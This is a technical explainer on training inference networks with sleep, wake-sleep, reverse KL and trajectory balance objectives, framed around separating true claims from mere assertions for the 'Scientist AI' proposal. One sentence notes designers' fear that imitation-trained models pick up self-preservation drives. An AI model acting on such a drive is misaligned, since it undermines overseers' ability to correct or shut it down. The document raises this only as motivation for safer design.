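# Training an inference network on a world model's posterior or on observed text

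## Why a claim's truth must be inferred from text

An inference network is a neural network that takes in observed data and estimates, in a single pass, the hidden facts behind them. Statisticians use such networks to estimate a model's unknown parameters from data, and language researchers use them to find structure in sentences that nobody has annotated. Some recent proposals for safer AI would use an inference network for a harder task, estimating which of the claims people write are true. The network would work alongside a world model, which describes how facts about the world give rise to text. Depending on how it is trained, the network could easily learn to treat whatever people assert as true.

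### The assertion and the fact

The sentence "source A says compound C is safe" involves two yes-or-no facts: whether source A made the statement and whether compound C is safe. Anyone with the document can check the first, but the document alone is not enough to settle the second, because source A may have run careful tests or may be selling the compound.

An ordinary language model has no separate variable for whether compound C is safe. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the research organization behind one of the proposals, says that such a model's probabilities measure how likely one string of words is to follow another. The model may give "safe" a high probability after "source A says compound C is" only because source A calls everything safe.

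*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the separation into the data. Most text is recorded as "communication acts", meaning that a named agent uttered these words in a particular venue on a particular date. Plain factual form is reserved for direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements. One example in the paper is a 2025 claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record that the Society made this claim is true, and accepting that record does not commit anyone to the claim itself.

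Whether the claim is true then becomes a truth variable, a hidden variable separate from the record of who said what. Some sentences have no truth variable, so the only thing to record is that someone said them. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, and Bengio and colleagues treat "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference.

Adding hidden variables makes a model more complicated, but it lets one fact account for many documents. If compound C really has some property, that helps to explain a lab report, a regulator's notice and a translation of either. A model made up only of assertions must account for each document separately.

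### Bayes' rule with one source

A world model is a generative model, meaning it assigns a joint probability p(z, x) to every combination of hidden facts z and observed text x. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) builds such models by first specifying a prior p(z), the probability of the hidden facts before observing the text, and then a likelihood p(x | z), the probability of the text given those facts. In the tutorial's simplest model, z is a single category, such as the topic of a document, and each category has its own word frequencies. z can also represent whether a claim is true.

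Multiplying the two gives p(z, x). Inference runs the other way, from text back to facts, and its result is the posterior, p(z | x), the probability the world model gives to the hidden facts once the text is known. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the total probability of the text, summed over every possible z.

Suppose the claim "compound C is safe" has a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose also that 80% of sources are careful and make the claim if and only if it is true, while the other 20% are indiscriminate and always make it. Source A makes the claim. Neither the truth of the claim nor the type of source is known, so z includes both and has four possible values.

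| Source A | Claim | Prior | Chance of the assertion | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | True | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Careful | False | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate | True | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Indiscriminate | False | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 0.6, which is p(x). The claim is true in two of the rows, with products of 0.4 and 0.1, so its posterior probability is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. By the same arithmetic, the probability that source A is indiscriminate rises from 0.2 to 1/3, because indiscriminate sources make more assertions than other sources.

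The assertion-truth shortcut infers that a claim is true just because the text asserts it. In the example, it gives the claim a probability of 1, while the posterior gives 0.83. This gap can be hard to notice because both methods would answer "true" to a yes-or-no question, and both would be right five times out of six. The gap matters when a decision depends on the probability, such as whether to swallow the compound.

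The gap between the posterior and the shortcut's value also widens when a claim has a low prior probability. If the same sources assert a claim with a prior of 0.01, the posterior is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 0.05, while the shortcut still gives 1.

The posterior of 0.83 follows from the world model's figures for the prior and for the honesty of sources. If those figures are wrong about the world, the posterior is too.

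### Why exact inference becomes intractable

A realistic problem soon needs many more than four rows. Suppose a second source also says that compound C is safe. If the two sources are independent, both would assert a false claim only if both were indiscriminate, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the posterior rises to 0.5 / 0.52, or 0.96. If the second source copied the first, its assertion adds no evidence and the posterior stays at 0.83. A world model that can tell these cases apart needs a hidden variable for whether the second source copied the first, and more such variables for each further source. Claims also bear on one another, since the safety of compound C may depend on what it breaks down into.

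Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations in the sum for p(x). Twenty variables give about a million combinations, and a hundred give about 10^30, which is too many for a computer to enumerate.

Kim and colleagues note that if the hidden variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, an algorithm can work out the total without visiting every combination. But when each word depends on several such chains at once, they write, the amount of computation is exponential again. Writing about the world is probably closer to the second case, since what a person says about a compound depends on the compound, the person's motives, what they have read and much else.

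*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. It is fairly easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet is harder, because one has to weigh every other way the grass could have got wet, including a sprinkler that nobody mentioned.

Comparing two explanations still takes little computation. Their posteriors share the denominator p(x), which cancels in the ratio and leaves only the two products. In the table, "indiscriminate and true" and "indiscriminate and false" both have a product of 0.1, so they are equally probable. This follows without computing the denominator, 0.6. The hard part is computing their combined posterior probability, which requires p(x).

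One response is to spend computation on each query as it arrives. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the classic method of this kind, moves repeatedly from one explanation to a neighboring one. If it runs for long enough, it visits each explanation about in proportion to its posterior probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues object that it can be very slow and inaccurate, in particular because it has trouble moving between separate groups of good explanations.

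### Paying for inference in advance

The alternative is to amortize inference by doing most of the computation upfront, in one long training run. Each later query then takes one pass through the trained network. This network is the sampler, written q(z | x). Given a text x, it approximates the posterior over the hidden facts z.

The term "amortized inference" has a history in cognitive science. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) criticized existing accounts of human reasoning for handling every query from scratch and discarding earlier computation. They argued that the brain faces many related queries, which makes reusing that computation useful. A similar change took place in machine learning. Kim and colleagues describe an older practice of fitting a separate approximation to the posterior for every text, each with its own round of optimization.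 An inference network replaces these separate fits with one function that takes any text as input.

Because the network applies a single function to every text, what it learns on one text carries over to others, including its mistakes. If the shared weights encode the assertion-truth shortcut, the network could make the same error on any query about a claim.

There is also a reason to use two components, a world model and a sampler, rather than one large network. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that it usually takes far less information to describe how a world works than to answer questions about it. In Go, their example, the rules fit on about a page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. But a program that implements the rules can generate as many games as the computing budget allows, and the network can learn from those. Similarly, a world model could generate hidden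 facts together with the text they would produce, and the sampler could learn from these examples.

### Measuring the distance from the posterior

Training needs some measure of how far the sampler is from the posterior. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. Both sum over the possible hidden facts z:

Forward KL: KL(p || q) = Σ p(z | x) log [ p(z | x) / q(z | x) ]

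Reverse KL: KL(q || p) = Σ q(z | x) log [ q(z | x) / p(z | x) ]

Forward KL weights each possibility by its posterior probability, so it penalizes a sampler that gives little probability to something the posterior makes likely. Reverse KL weights each possibility by the sampler's own probability, so it penalizes a sampler that gives probability to something the posterior makes unlikely.

The example with one source shows how different the two can be. Its posterior is 5/6 for "true" and 1/6 for "false." Take a sampler that has nearly adopted the shortcut and gives 0.99 and 0.01. With natural logarithms:

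Forward KL = 5/6 × log(0.833 / 0.99) + 1/6 × log(0.167 / 0.01) ≈ 0.33

Reverse KL = 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.833) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.167) ≈ 0.14

If the sampler assigns probability 1 to "true" and 0 to "false", forward KL becomes infinite because the posterior assigns "false" a probability of 1/6. Reverse KL rises only to 0.18 because the sampler gives "false" zero weight, so that term drops out of the sum.

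Reverse KL is stricter in the opposite case, when the sampler gives probability to a value that the posterior rules out. In the example, if source A says nothing, the claim must be false, because a careful source would have spoken if the claim were true and an indiscriminate source always speaks. A sampler that still gives "true" a probability of 0.05 has an infinite reverse KL but a forward KL of only 0.05.

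Both directions of the KL divergence are zero only when the sampler equals the posterior, so with a flexible enough network and unlimited training, the choice between them would not matter. Real samplers fall short, and the choice affects the errors that remain. For instance, *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) found that forward KL was better at capturing posteriors with several separate peaks in low-dimensional problems. But forward KL, unlike reverse KL, requires averaging over the posterior, which nobody can compute. Practical training losses are largely ways around that difficulty.

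### Where the question comes from

These issues became pressing with "Scientist AI," a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The designers fear that models trained to imitate or please people will pick up human drives such as self-preservation, so they would train a system to estimate what is true instead. This is an improvement only if the system estimates what is true rather than what people tend to say.

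According to the 2025 paper, the inference network could, in principle, learn from the world model's synthetic data alone. The correct value of the truth variable is known in that data, even when a source asserts something false, so a sampler that took the shortcut of treating assertions as true would do measurably worse. Training on real documents offers no such check, because they seldom come with the truth labeled. Training the sampler on the world model's own posterior moves at least some of the risk of the shortcut onto the world model. If the world model contained only careful sources, its posterior probability that an assertion is true would be 1, and a sampler that matched it perfectly would reproduce the shortcut. Whether all of the risk moves to the world model is one of two questions that need an answer.

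Some training objectives produce samplers that drop minority hypotheses, which are explanations with a small but not negligible share of the posterior. With compound C, the minority hypothesis is that the compound is not safe and source A would have made the same claim whether or not it was true. This hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1/6, so a sampler that drops it will assign the claim a probability of 1, while the world model assigns it 5/6.

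## What each training objective asks the sampler to learn

Nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic text, so a training loss has to move the sampler toward it indirectly. The sleep objective, reweighted wake-sleep, reverse KL and trajectory balance all do this using a world model. The loss used to train ordinary language models involves no world model and has a different minimum.

The compound C example is small enough to check each loss by hand. Here z stands only for whether the claim is true, and a hypothesis is one possible value of z. We sum the probabilities over the two types of source. When x is source A's assertion, p(true, x) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and p(false, x) = 0.1, so p(x) = 0.6 and the posterior probability of "true" is 5/6.

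### The sleep objective

The world model can generate training pairs by drawing hidden facts z from the prior and then a text x from the likelihood. The sleep objective trains the sampler to recover the facts from the text:

Sleep loss = − E log q(z | x), with (z, x) drawn from p(z, x)

E is the average over the pairs. The loss is low when the sampler gives high probability to the facts behind each text.

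Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, derive this loss from forward KL, averaged over the texts that the world model generates:

E over p(x) of KL(p(z | x) || q(z | x)) = E over p(z, x) of [ log p(z | x) − log q(z | x) ]

The left side averages over texts and then, for each text, over its posterior. Since p(x) p(z | x) = p(z, x), this equals a single average over pairs drawn from p(z, x). The term log p(z | x) does not depend on the sampler, so training cannot change it. The remaining term is the sleep loss. A flexible enough network therefore reaches the minimum when q(z | x) = p(z | x) for every text that the world model can generate.

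Training with the sleep objective doesn't require computing the posterior, because drawing facts and then text from the world model produces pairs in the same proportions as drawing a text and then facts from its posterior. However, this method doesn't allow choosing the text, so getting a posterior sample for a particular newspaper article would mean waiting until the world model happened to generate that article word for word.

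Suppose the world model generates 1,000 pairs in exactly the expected proportions. The assertion appears in 600 of the texts, and the claim is true in 500 of those. On these 600 texts, a sampler that assigns "true" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.78, while one that assigns it 5/6 has an average loss of 0.45. The difference of 0.33 is the forward KL of the near-shortcut sampler.

Training on these pairs requires only sampling from p(z, x), not computing its value. The sleep objective can therefore be used with a model that generates observations but gives no way to calculate their probability. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Ou, 2019) calls this an implicit model. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu et al., 2023) notes that such models are common in science, where a simulator can run an experiment but gives no likelihood for the outcome.

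### Reweighted wake-sleep

Text from a world model may not look much like what people write, especially early in training. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) describes an update for the sampler that uses observed text. The full algorithm also trains the world model and can include the sleep objective, but this report uses "reweighted wake-sleep" to mean only the sampler update on observed text.

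The goal is again a low forward KL, now averaged over real documents. A real document has no correct z attached, and drawing one from the posterior is the very problem the sampler is supposed to solve. The algorithm instead draws K hypotheses from the current sampler and corrects for their having come from the wrong distribution. Hypothesis z_k receives the weight

w_k = p(z_k, x) / q(z_k | x)

Dividing each weight by the total makes them sum to one. With v_k for the normalized weights, the loss is

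Reweighted loss = − Σ v_k log q(z_k | x)

Each update treats the weights as constants and changes only log q(z_k | x).

The weights work because dividing by q(z | x) cancels how often the sampler proposes each hypothesis. Averaged over the sampler's draws, w times any quantity equals p(x) times that quantity's posterior average, and w alone equals p(x). Normalizing therefore cancels p(x), so the posterior average can be estimated without knowing p(x).

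Suppose an untrained sampler gives "true" and "false" a probability of 0.5 each. "True" then has a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and "false" has a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If six draws produce three of each, the weights total 3.6, and "true" accounts for 3 of that, or 5/6. The update moves the sampler's probability of "true" from 0.5 toward its posterior probability.

Six draws will often split less evenly, and the normalized weights are also biased when K is small. Le and colleagues note that the bias shrinks as K grows, so the minimizer approaches the posterior at the observed texts. Bornschein and Bengio typically train with K = 5. With K = 1 the update would be useless. The single weight always normalizes to 1, however improbable the hypothesis, so the changes to the sampler average out to zero.

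The ratio p(z, x) / q(z | x) can also be used to check whether the sampler matches the posterior. If it does, the ratio equals p(x) for every hypothesis. Here, 0.5 / (5/6) and 0.1 / (1/6) are both 0.6. For the sampler that gives the hypotheses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the ratios are about 0.505 and 10. Reverse KL and trajectory balance both use this ratio but turn it into a loss in different ways.

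### Reverse KL and the evidence lower bound

Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own distribution, so obtaining hypotheses is easy. The awkward part is the posterior inside the logarithm. Replacing p(z | x) with p(z, x) / p(x) isolates the quantity that nobody can compute:

KL(q(z | x) || p(z | x)) = Σ q(z | x) log [ q(z | x) / p(z, x) ] + log p(x)

Moving the sum to the other side gives

log p(x) = Σ q(z | x) log [ p(z, x) / q(z | x) ] + KL(q(z | x) || p(z | x))

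The sum in this second equation is the evidence lower bound, where "evidence" is another name for p(x). KL is never negative, so the sum cannot exceed log p(x). For a fixed world model and a fixed text, log p(x) is constant, so raising the bound lowers reverse KL by the same amount. The loss is the negative of the bound. Its minimizer is the posterior at each observed text, if the network can represent it.

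With compound C, log p(x) = log 0.6 = −0.51. The near-shortcut sampler's bound is 0.99 × log(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.01 × log(0.1 / 0.01), or −0.65. The gap of 0.14 is the sampler's reverse KL.

Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives the bound in another form:

Evidence lower bound = E over q of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) || p(z))

The first term is higher when the sampler gives more probability to facts that make the text likely. Source A always asserts a claim if it is true and has a 0.2 chance of asserting it if it is false, so this term alone would raise the probability of "true" to 1. The second term penalizes departures from the prior, which here is 0.5 for each answer. With both terms, the objective is highest when the probability of "true" is 5/6.

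The bound is hard to optimize because changing the sampler also changes which hypotheses it draws. For continuous variables, the reparameterization trick works well: it writes z as a smooth function of the sampler's outputs and random noise. No such function exists for truth variables, because they are yes-or-no. Some methods let the variable take intermediate values during training, such as 0.8, where 0 is "no" and 1 is "yes". Le and colleagues object that this can be impractical for a model that branches on the answer. If a world model generates one kind of text when a source copied and another when it did not, an intermediate value forces it to run both branches, and the number of branches can grow exponentially.

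The remaining option is to draw definite answers and use

[ log q(z | x) − log p(z, x) ] × ∇ log q(z | x)

as an estimate of the gradient, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the sampler's parameters. This estimator, often called REINFORCE, is correct on average but noisy.

Using more draws does not always help. The importance weighted autoencoder, a variant of this approach, tightens the bound by averaging the ratio p(z, x) / q(z | x) over K draws before taking the logarithm. According to Le and colleagues, the tighter bound helps the world model when both networks train together, but the sampler's signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to 1/√K. For K above 1, the loss is also no longer a KL divergence between the sampler and the posterior in either direction.

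### Trajectory balance

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object through a series of choices. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. For instance, researchers have used GFlowNets to assemble candidate drug molecules from chemical building blocks, scoring each molecule by how strongly it is predicted to bind to a protein. A sampler can build a full hypothesis z in the same way, with p(z, x) as the score. It might first sample whether source A is careful and then, given that answer, whether the claim is true.

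Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, propose a loss that covers the whole series of choices at once. Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighboring steps, so information about a good final result could take many updates to reach the first choice. Their general loss also accounts for the several routes by which one might assemble the same molecule. If the sampler settles the facts in a fixed order, each hypothesis has only one route, and the loss for a text x reduces to

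Trajectory balance loss = ( log Z(x) + log q(z | x) − log p(z, x) )²

Here q(z | x) is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Z(x) is also learned, and a network that handles many texts must output a value of Z for each one.

Suppose the loss is zero for every z. Then

Z(x) q(z | x) = p(z, x) for every z

Summing both sides over all z gives Z(x) = p(x), because the probabilities q(z | x) sum to 1 and the right side sums to p(x). Dividing both sides by p(x) then gives q(z | x) = p(z, x) / p(x), which is the posterior. As a by-product, the network also learns p(x), the quantity that made exact inference intractable.

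The near-shortcut sampler cannot reach zero loss because no single Z(x) balances the equation for both hypotheses. Z(x) would have to equal the ratio p(z, x) / q(z | x), which is 0.5 / 0.99, or 0.505, for "true" and 0.1 / 0.01, or 10, for "false." The two ratios are equal only when q is the posterior, and both are then 0.6.

Hypotheses that the world model rules out cause a technical problem. The full table includes a careful source asserting a false claim, which has p(z, x) = 0, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Whitammer and colleagues assume that every score is positive and suggest adding small constants where this fails.

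The proof requires zero loss on every hypothesis, but a training run can try only some of them, so the guarantee assumes that training has a nonzero chance of trying each one. On-policy training draws hypotheses from the sampler itself, while off-policy training draws them from elsewhere, such as a flattened version of the sampler that makes unlikely choices more likely. Off-policy training needs no correcting weights because the loss is zero when the sampler matches the posterior, wherever the hypotheses come from.

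On-policy, trajectory balance turns out to be closely related to reverse KL. With respect to the sampler's parameters, the gradient of the squared loss is

2 [ log Z(x) + log q(z | x) − log p(z, x) ] × ∇ log q(z | x)

The average of ∇ log q(z | x) over the sampler's own draws is zero, because the probabilities must sum to one. The term log Z(x) is the same for every z, so it drops out of the average. The rest is twice the gradient of reverse KL. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves the result in a more general setting and shows that Z(x) then only reduces noise. On-policy trajectory balance should therefore share reverse KL's tendency to lose hypotheses, but off-policy training can behave differently.

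### Fitting text directly

An ordinary language model learns from text alone. Let x be the beginning of a document and y the text that follows. The loss is

Text loss = − E log q(y | x), with x and y both taken from real documents

In this formula, q is a distribution over text, and z does not appear. The loss equals the inherent unpredictability of y, which training cannot change, plus the average of KL(p_data(y | x) || q(y | x)), where p_data is the distribution of what people write. The loss is lowest when q(y | x) = p_data(y | x). This is a forward KL, as in the sleep objective, but with p_data in place of the posterior.

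Kim and colleagues describe how such a model assigns a probability to a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. They think these models do this so well that adding hidden variables requires a very good reason. Separating what is true from what people assert is arguably one.

With compound C, direct fitting would learn p(x), the probability that source A makes the claim, which is 0.6. This describes source A's behavior and differs from the probability that the claim is true, which is 0.5 under the prior and 0.83 under the posterior, after source A has asserted it.

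When a document asks a question, the training target is still how often each answer follows in the text. The loss does not distinguish answers based on testing from answers based on trust. Suppose that many documents report source A's assertion and then ask whether compound C is safe. If 95% of the writers believe source A and answer "yes," the minimizer gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and more documents or a larger network will bring the model closer to that value. If every writer had instead tested the compound and reported the result honestly, "yes" would follow 5/6 of the time, and the model's answer would match the posterior.

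A language model might still form an internal estimate of whether compound C is safe, because knowing the facts often helps predict what people will write. But the text loss rewards the model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it is accurate.

### Two meanings of "trained on data"

The sleep objective, reverse KL and trajectory balance differ in what they require from the world model. One common grouping puts all three under training on the world model, separate from training on data, because they all lead to the posterior.

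| Objective | Texts x | Hypotheses z | Required from the world model | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Generated by the world model | Generated with the text | Samples | Posterior, on texts the world model can generate |
| Reweighted wake-sleep | Observed | K weighted draws from the sampler | Values of p(z, x) | Posterior at observed texts, as K grows |
| Reverse KL | Usually observed | Draws from the sampler | Values of p(z, x) | Posterior at those texts |
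| Trajectory balance | Usually observed | The sampler or another source | Values of p(z, x) | Posterior at those texts, with Z(x) = p(x) |
| Direct fitting | Observed | None | Nothing | What people write after x |

Only the sleep objective needs samples from the world model. Reweighted wake-sleep, reverse KL and trajectory balance need its density p(z, x) for a given hypothesis z and text x. A simulator that produces text without probabilities therefore supports only the sleep objective. With a formula for p(z, x), the other three can train a sampler on real documents without generating artificial ones.

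"Trained on data" can mean that the inputs are observed or that the targets are. Reverse KL usually has observed inputs: the sampler takes a real document as input and proposes hidden facts, which the world model scores. Direct fitting has both observed inputs and observed targets, because the loss compares the network's output with what somebody wrote. The network is trained to reproduce what people assert only when the targets are observed.

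If a collection of documents contains ten thousand separate copies of source A's assertion, a sampler trained with reverse KL receives the same input ten thousand times. The scores are 0.5 for "true" and 0.1 for "false" each time, so the minimizer still gives "true" a probability of 5/6. Under direct fitting, each copy is another example of what to write, so the probability of the assertion rises. Repetition would have to change the world model first to affect a sampler trained with reverse KL.

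Observed targets can also be labels. Suppose annotators read each document and mark the claim as true or false, and a network learns to predict their marks by minimizing − E log q(z | x). This is the same formula as the sleep loss, but z now comes from people, so the minimizer is the share of annotators who would mark the claim as true. If annotators tend to believe what they read, the network learns the assertion-truth shortcut from them.

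Training on observed text gives the sampler the kind of text it will later have to interpret, whereas the sleep objective trains it on whatever text the world model generates. But each generated text comes with a hypothesis drawn from the exact posterior, while reweighted wake-sleep, reverse KL and on-policy trajectory balance depend on hypotheses that an imperfect sampler proposes. Bornschein and Bengio mention a compromise called contrastive wake-sleep, which infers the most abstract hidden variables of a real observation, alters them slightly and generates a new observation from the result. The hidden variables behind the new observation are known, and the new pair stays fairly close to real data.

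### The wake-sleep loop

So far the world model has stayed fixed, but in practice it also has to learn. The sleep objective is named after the wake-sleep algorithm, which trains the sampler and the world model in turn. Hinton et al. (1995) introduced the algorithm as a way for a neural network to find structure in unlabeled data. Their network had "recognition" connections, which ran from the data up to layers of hidden units, and "generative" connections, which ran back down. The recognition connections correspond to the sampler, and the generative connections to the world model.

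The loop alternates between two steps:

1. In the wake step, the algorithm takes a real observation x and draws hidden facts z from the sampler. It then treats (z, x) as a complete example and adjusts the world model to make the pair more probable, raising log p(z, x).
2. In the sleep step, the algorithm draws a pair (z, x) from the world model and adjusts the sampler to make those hidden facts more probable, raising log q(z | x).

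Hinton and his co-authors called the generated observations "fantasies." Every unit in their network was either on or off, and learning used a simple local rule that didn't require anyone to supply the right answer. In the wake step, each generative connection changed in proportion to the difference between a unit's actual state and the probability that the generative connections had given to that unit being on. The sleep step did the same for the recognition connections.

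Hinton and his co-authors motivated the algorithm with a problem in data compression. A sender can transmit an observation by first sending its hidden description and then whatever the description leaves out, and the aim is to use as few bits as possible. They showed that choosing at random among descriptions can use fewer bits than always choosing the shortest, because the choice itself can carry other information. Suppose sending the observation takes 4 bits with either of two descriptions. Choosing between them at random can carry one bit of other information, which brings the effective length down to 3 bits. In terms of probability, a length of 4 bits corresponds to p(z, x) = 1/16. The two descriptions together have a probability of 1/8, which corresponds to 3 bits. The effective length is the negative evidence lower bound, measured in bits, and it is lowest when the sampler matches the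 posterior.

The wake step raises this bound by updating the world model. To raise it by updating the sampler, the sleep step would have to lower reverse KL, but it lowers forward KL, as Hinton and his co-authors acknowledged in a note to their paper. The two steps therefore do not improve a common quantity. Deleu writes that wake-sleep, unlike the classic expectation-maximization algorithm, is not guaranteed to converge to a maximum of the likelihood. Le and colleagues say they have found no empirical evidence that the lack of a common objective is a problem.

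They are more concerned that the sampler trains on generated observations. Hinton and his co-authors had also warned that fantasies generated early in training would look quite different from the training data. This difference disappears if the world model eventually reproduces the distribution of real data, and the loop can then settle where p(x) matches that distribution and q(z | x) matches the world model's posterior.

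The original wake step trains the world model on one unweighted draw from the sampler. If the sampler has learned the assertion-truth shortcut, the world model trains on pairs in which every asserted claim is true, so the sampler's error can spread to the model meant to correct it. Bornschein and Bengio replace the single draw with K weighted draws, using the same weights as in the sampler's update. They show that the original algorithm uses the K = 1 case of this method for the world model and the sleep step for the sampler.

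The 1995 sampler also chose the state of each hidden unit independently of the others in its layer, given the layer below, so it could not represent that one of two causes is present but probably not both. For source A, the posterior gives "careful" a probability of 2/3 and "false" a probability of 1/6. The world model rules out a careful source asserting a false claim, but a sampler that treats the two as independent gives that combination a probability of 1/9.

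For an independent sampler, log q(z | x) in the sleep objective splits into one term for the source and one for the claim, and minimizing the loss gives each its correct marginal probability. The best independent sampler therefore still gives "true" a probability of 5/6, although its joint probabilities are wrong. Minimizing reverse KL can instead produce a sampler that drops a hypothesis entirely.

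Hinton and his co-authors called the restriction "potentially very serious" but argued that it was not fatal, because the wake step favors world models whose posteriors the sampler can match. Bornschein and Bengio instead made the sampler more flexible by letting each hidden variable depend on those already sampled. Such a sampler could first draw whether source A is careful or indiscriminate. It would then give "false" a probability of zero if the source is careful, and give "true" and "false" 0.5 each if it is indiscriminate, which reproduces the posterior for all four combinations.

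## How a sampler comes to drop a minority hypothesis

A sampler can lose a minority hypothesis because the sampler's form is too simple to express the posterior, or because it never tries the hypothesis during training. A more flexible network solves the first problem but may not solve the second. Either problem can bring a sampler close to the assertion-truth shortcut even when the world model behind it is right.

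### A sampler too simple for the posterior

Suppose two reports say that compound C is safe. Let T be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let S be 1 if the sources are independent and 0 if they are not. The world model's posterior assigns probability 0.80 to a true claim from independent sources (T = 1, S = 1) and 0.18 to the minority hypothesis that the claim is false and the sources share one error (T = 0, S = 0). The other two combinations have probability 0.01 each, so the probability that the claim is false is 0.19.

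Now take a sampler that draws T and S separately, as the 1995 wake-sleep network did with the units in a layer. Two numbers describe it completely: a, its probability that the claim is true, and b, its probability that the sources are independent. Setting the derivative of reverse KL with respect to a to zero gives

log [ a / (1 − a) ] = b log(0.80 / 0.01) + (1 − b) log(0.01 / 0.18)

The condition for b is the same with a and b exchanged. The left side is the sampler's log odds that the claim is true. The right side averages the posterior's log odds over the two values of S. The claim is 80 times as likely to be true as false if the sources are independent, and 18 times as likely to be false as true if they are not. Once b is fairly high, the 80-to-1 odds dominate the average and raise a, which raises b further. Both converge to 0.986.

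| Claim | Sources | Posterior | Sampler, reverse KL | Sampler, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Independent | 0.80 | 0.973 | 0.656 |
| False | Not independent | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.036 |
| True | Not independent | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.154 |
| False | Independent | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.154 |
| False, in total | | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.19 |

With reverse KL, the probability that the claim is false falls from 0.19 to about 0.014. The remaining reverse KL is about 0.197 nats (natural-log units), and further training of this sampler cannot reduce it.

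A compromise would have a higher reverse KL. To give the shared error its full 0.18, a sampler that draws T and S separately, using the same probabilities for both, has to give T = 0 and S = 0 a probability of 0.42 each, since 0.42 × 0.42 is about 0.18. It would then draw a mixed combination almost half the time, and reverse KL penalizes this heavily because the posterior gives those combinations only 0.02 between them. Even the correct marginal probabilities, a = b = 0.81, give a reverse KL of 0.65, so training that started from them would move away.

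Reverse KL has a second, worse local minimum at a = b = 0.11, where its value is 1.57. There the sampler has settled on the shared error and mostly dropped the leading explanation. When a and b start equal, gradient descent ends at this minimum if they start below about 0.24, and at 0.986 if they start above that. So training with reverse KL does not always keep the most probable explanation, and which one it keeps can depend on the starting point.

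Forward KL gives the same simple sampler the correct marginals, so "the claim is false" keeps its probability of 0.19. But the sampler gets the probabilities of the combinations wrong. It gives each mixed combination about 0.15, fifteen times its posterior probability, and the shared error only 0.036. The sampler's overall probability that the claim is true is correct at 0.81. Conditional on the sources not being independent, it should fall to 0.05, but the sampler still gives 0.81.

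The inaccuracy from forward KL is easier to correct afterward than the one from reverse KL. Le and colleagues point out that a sampler whose draws will be importance-weighted needs to cover everything the posterior covers. Weighting each draw from the forward KL sampler by its posterior probability divided by its sampler probability restores the right proportions. The shared error turns up about once in 28 draws from that sampler, compared with about once in 5,400 from the reverse KL sampler.

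### A hypothesis that training never draws

A sampler that draws S first, and then T given S, can match this posterior exactly. It gives S = 1 a probability of 0.81, then gives T = 1 a probability of 0.988 if the sources are independent and 0.053 if they are not. Both directions of KL are zero at that point, and neither has another local minimum with a sampler this flexible.

Training can still fail to get there. Suppose the sampler gives the shared error a probability of 10⁻⁶ and divides the rest among the other three combinations in the right proportions. If Z(x) has its correct value, p(x), the trajectory balance loss on the shared error is

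( log(10⁻⁶ / 0.18) )² = (−12.1)² ≈ 146

This error is enormous, but it appears in only about one in a million on-policy training draws, so a run of 100,000 draws has roughly a 10% chance of including it.

The loss on the other hypotheses does not show that one has been dropped. Z(x) is also learned, and it settles near 0.82 p(x), the total score of the hypotheses that the sampler draws. The loss on each of them is then close to zero, so the sampler would appear from the training curve to have converged, while its estimate of p(x) would be 18% too low.

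A sampler can plausibly give a probability of 10⁻⁶ to a hypothesis that should get 0.18. A world model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion combinations, so an untrained sampler that gives each variable even odds starts every combination near 10⁻⁹. Training then raises the probability of whichever good explanations the sampler finds first. A shared error may require several variables to change together (who copied whom, what the original mistake was, why nobody caught it), and changing only one of them can make the explanation worse.

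The sampler can stay stuck even without a false minimum, because the gradient of reverse KL can be very small. At this point, the gradient with respect to the log odds of the shared error has the right sign but is only about 0.000012, because reverse KL weights each hypothesis by the sampler's own probability. The gradient of forward KL is 0.18, about 15,000 times as large.

### Why changing the loss is not enough

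On-policy trajectory balance also has this weak gradient, because its average gradient is twice that of reverse KL. Whitammer and colleagues had already derived a version of this result in an appendix to the original trajectory balance paper, where they also showed that trajectory balance gives less noisy gradients near the optimum. A sampler that has missed a large hypothesis is not near the optimum, so the lower noise helps it little.

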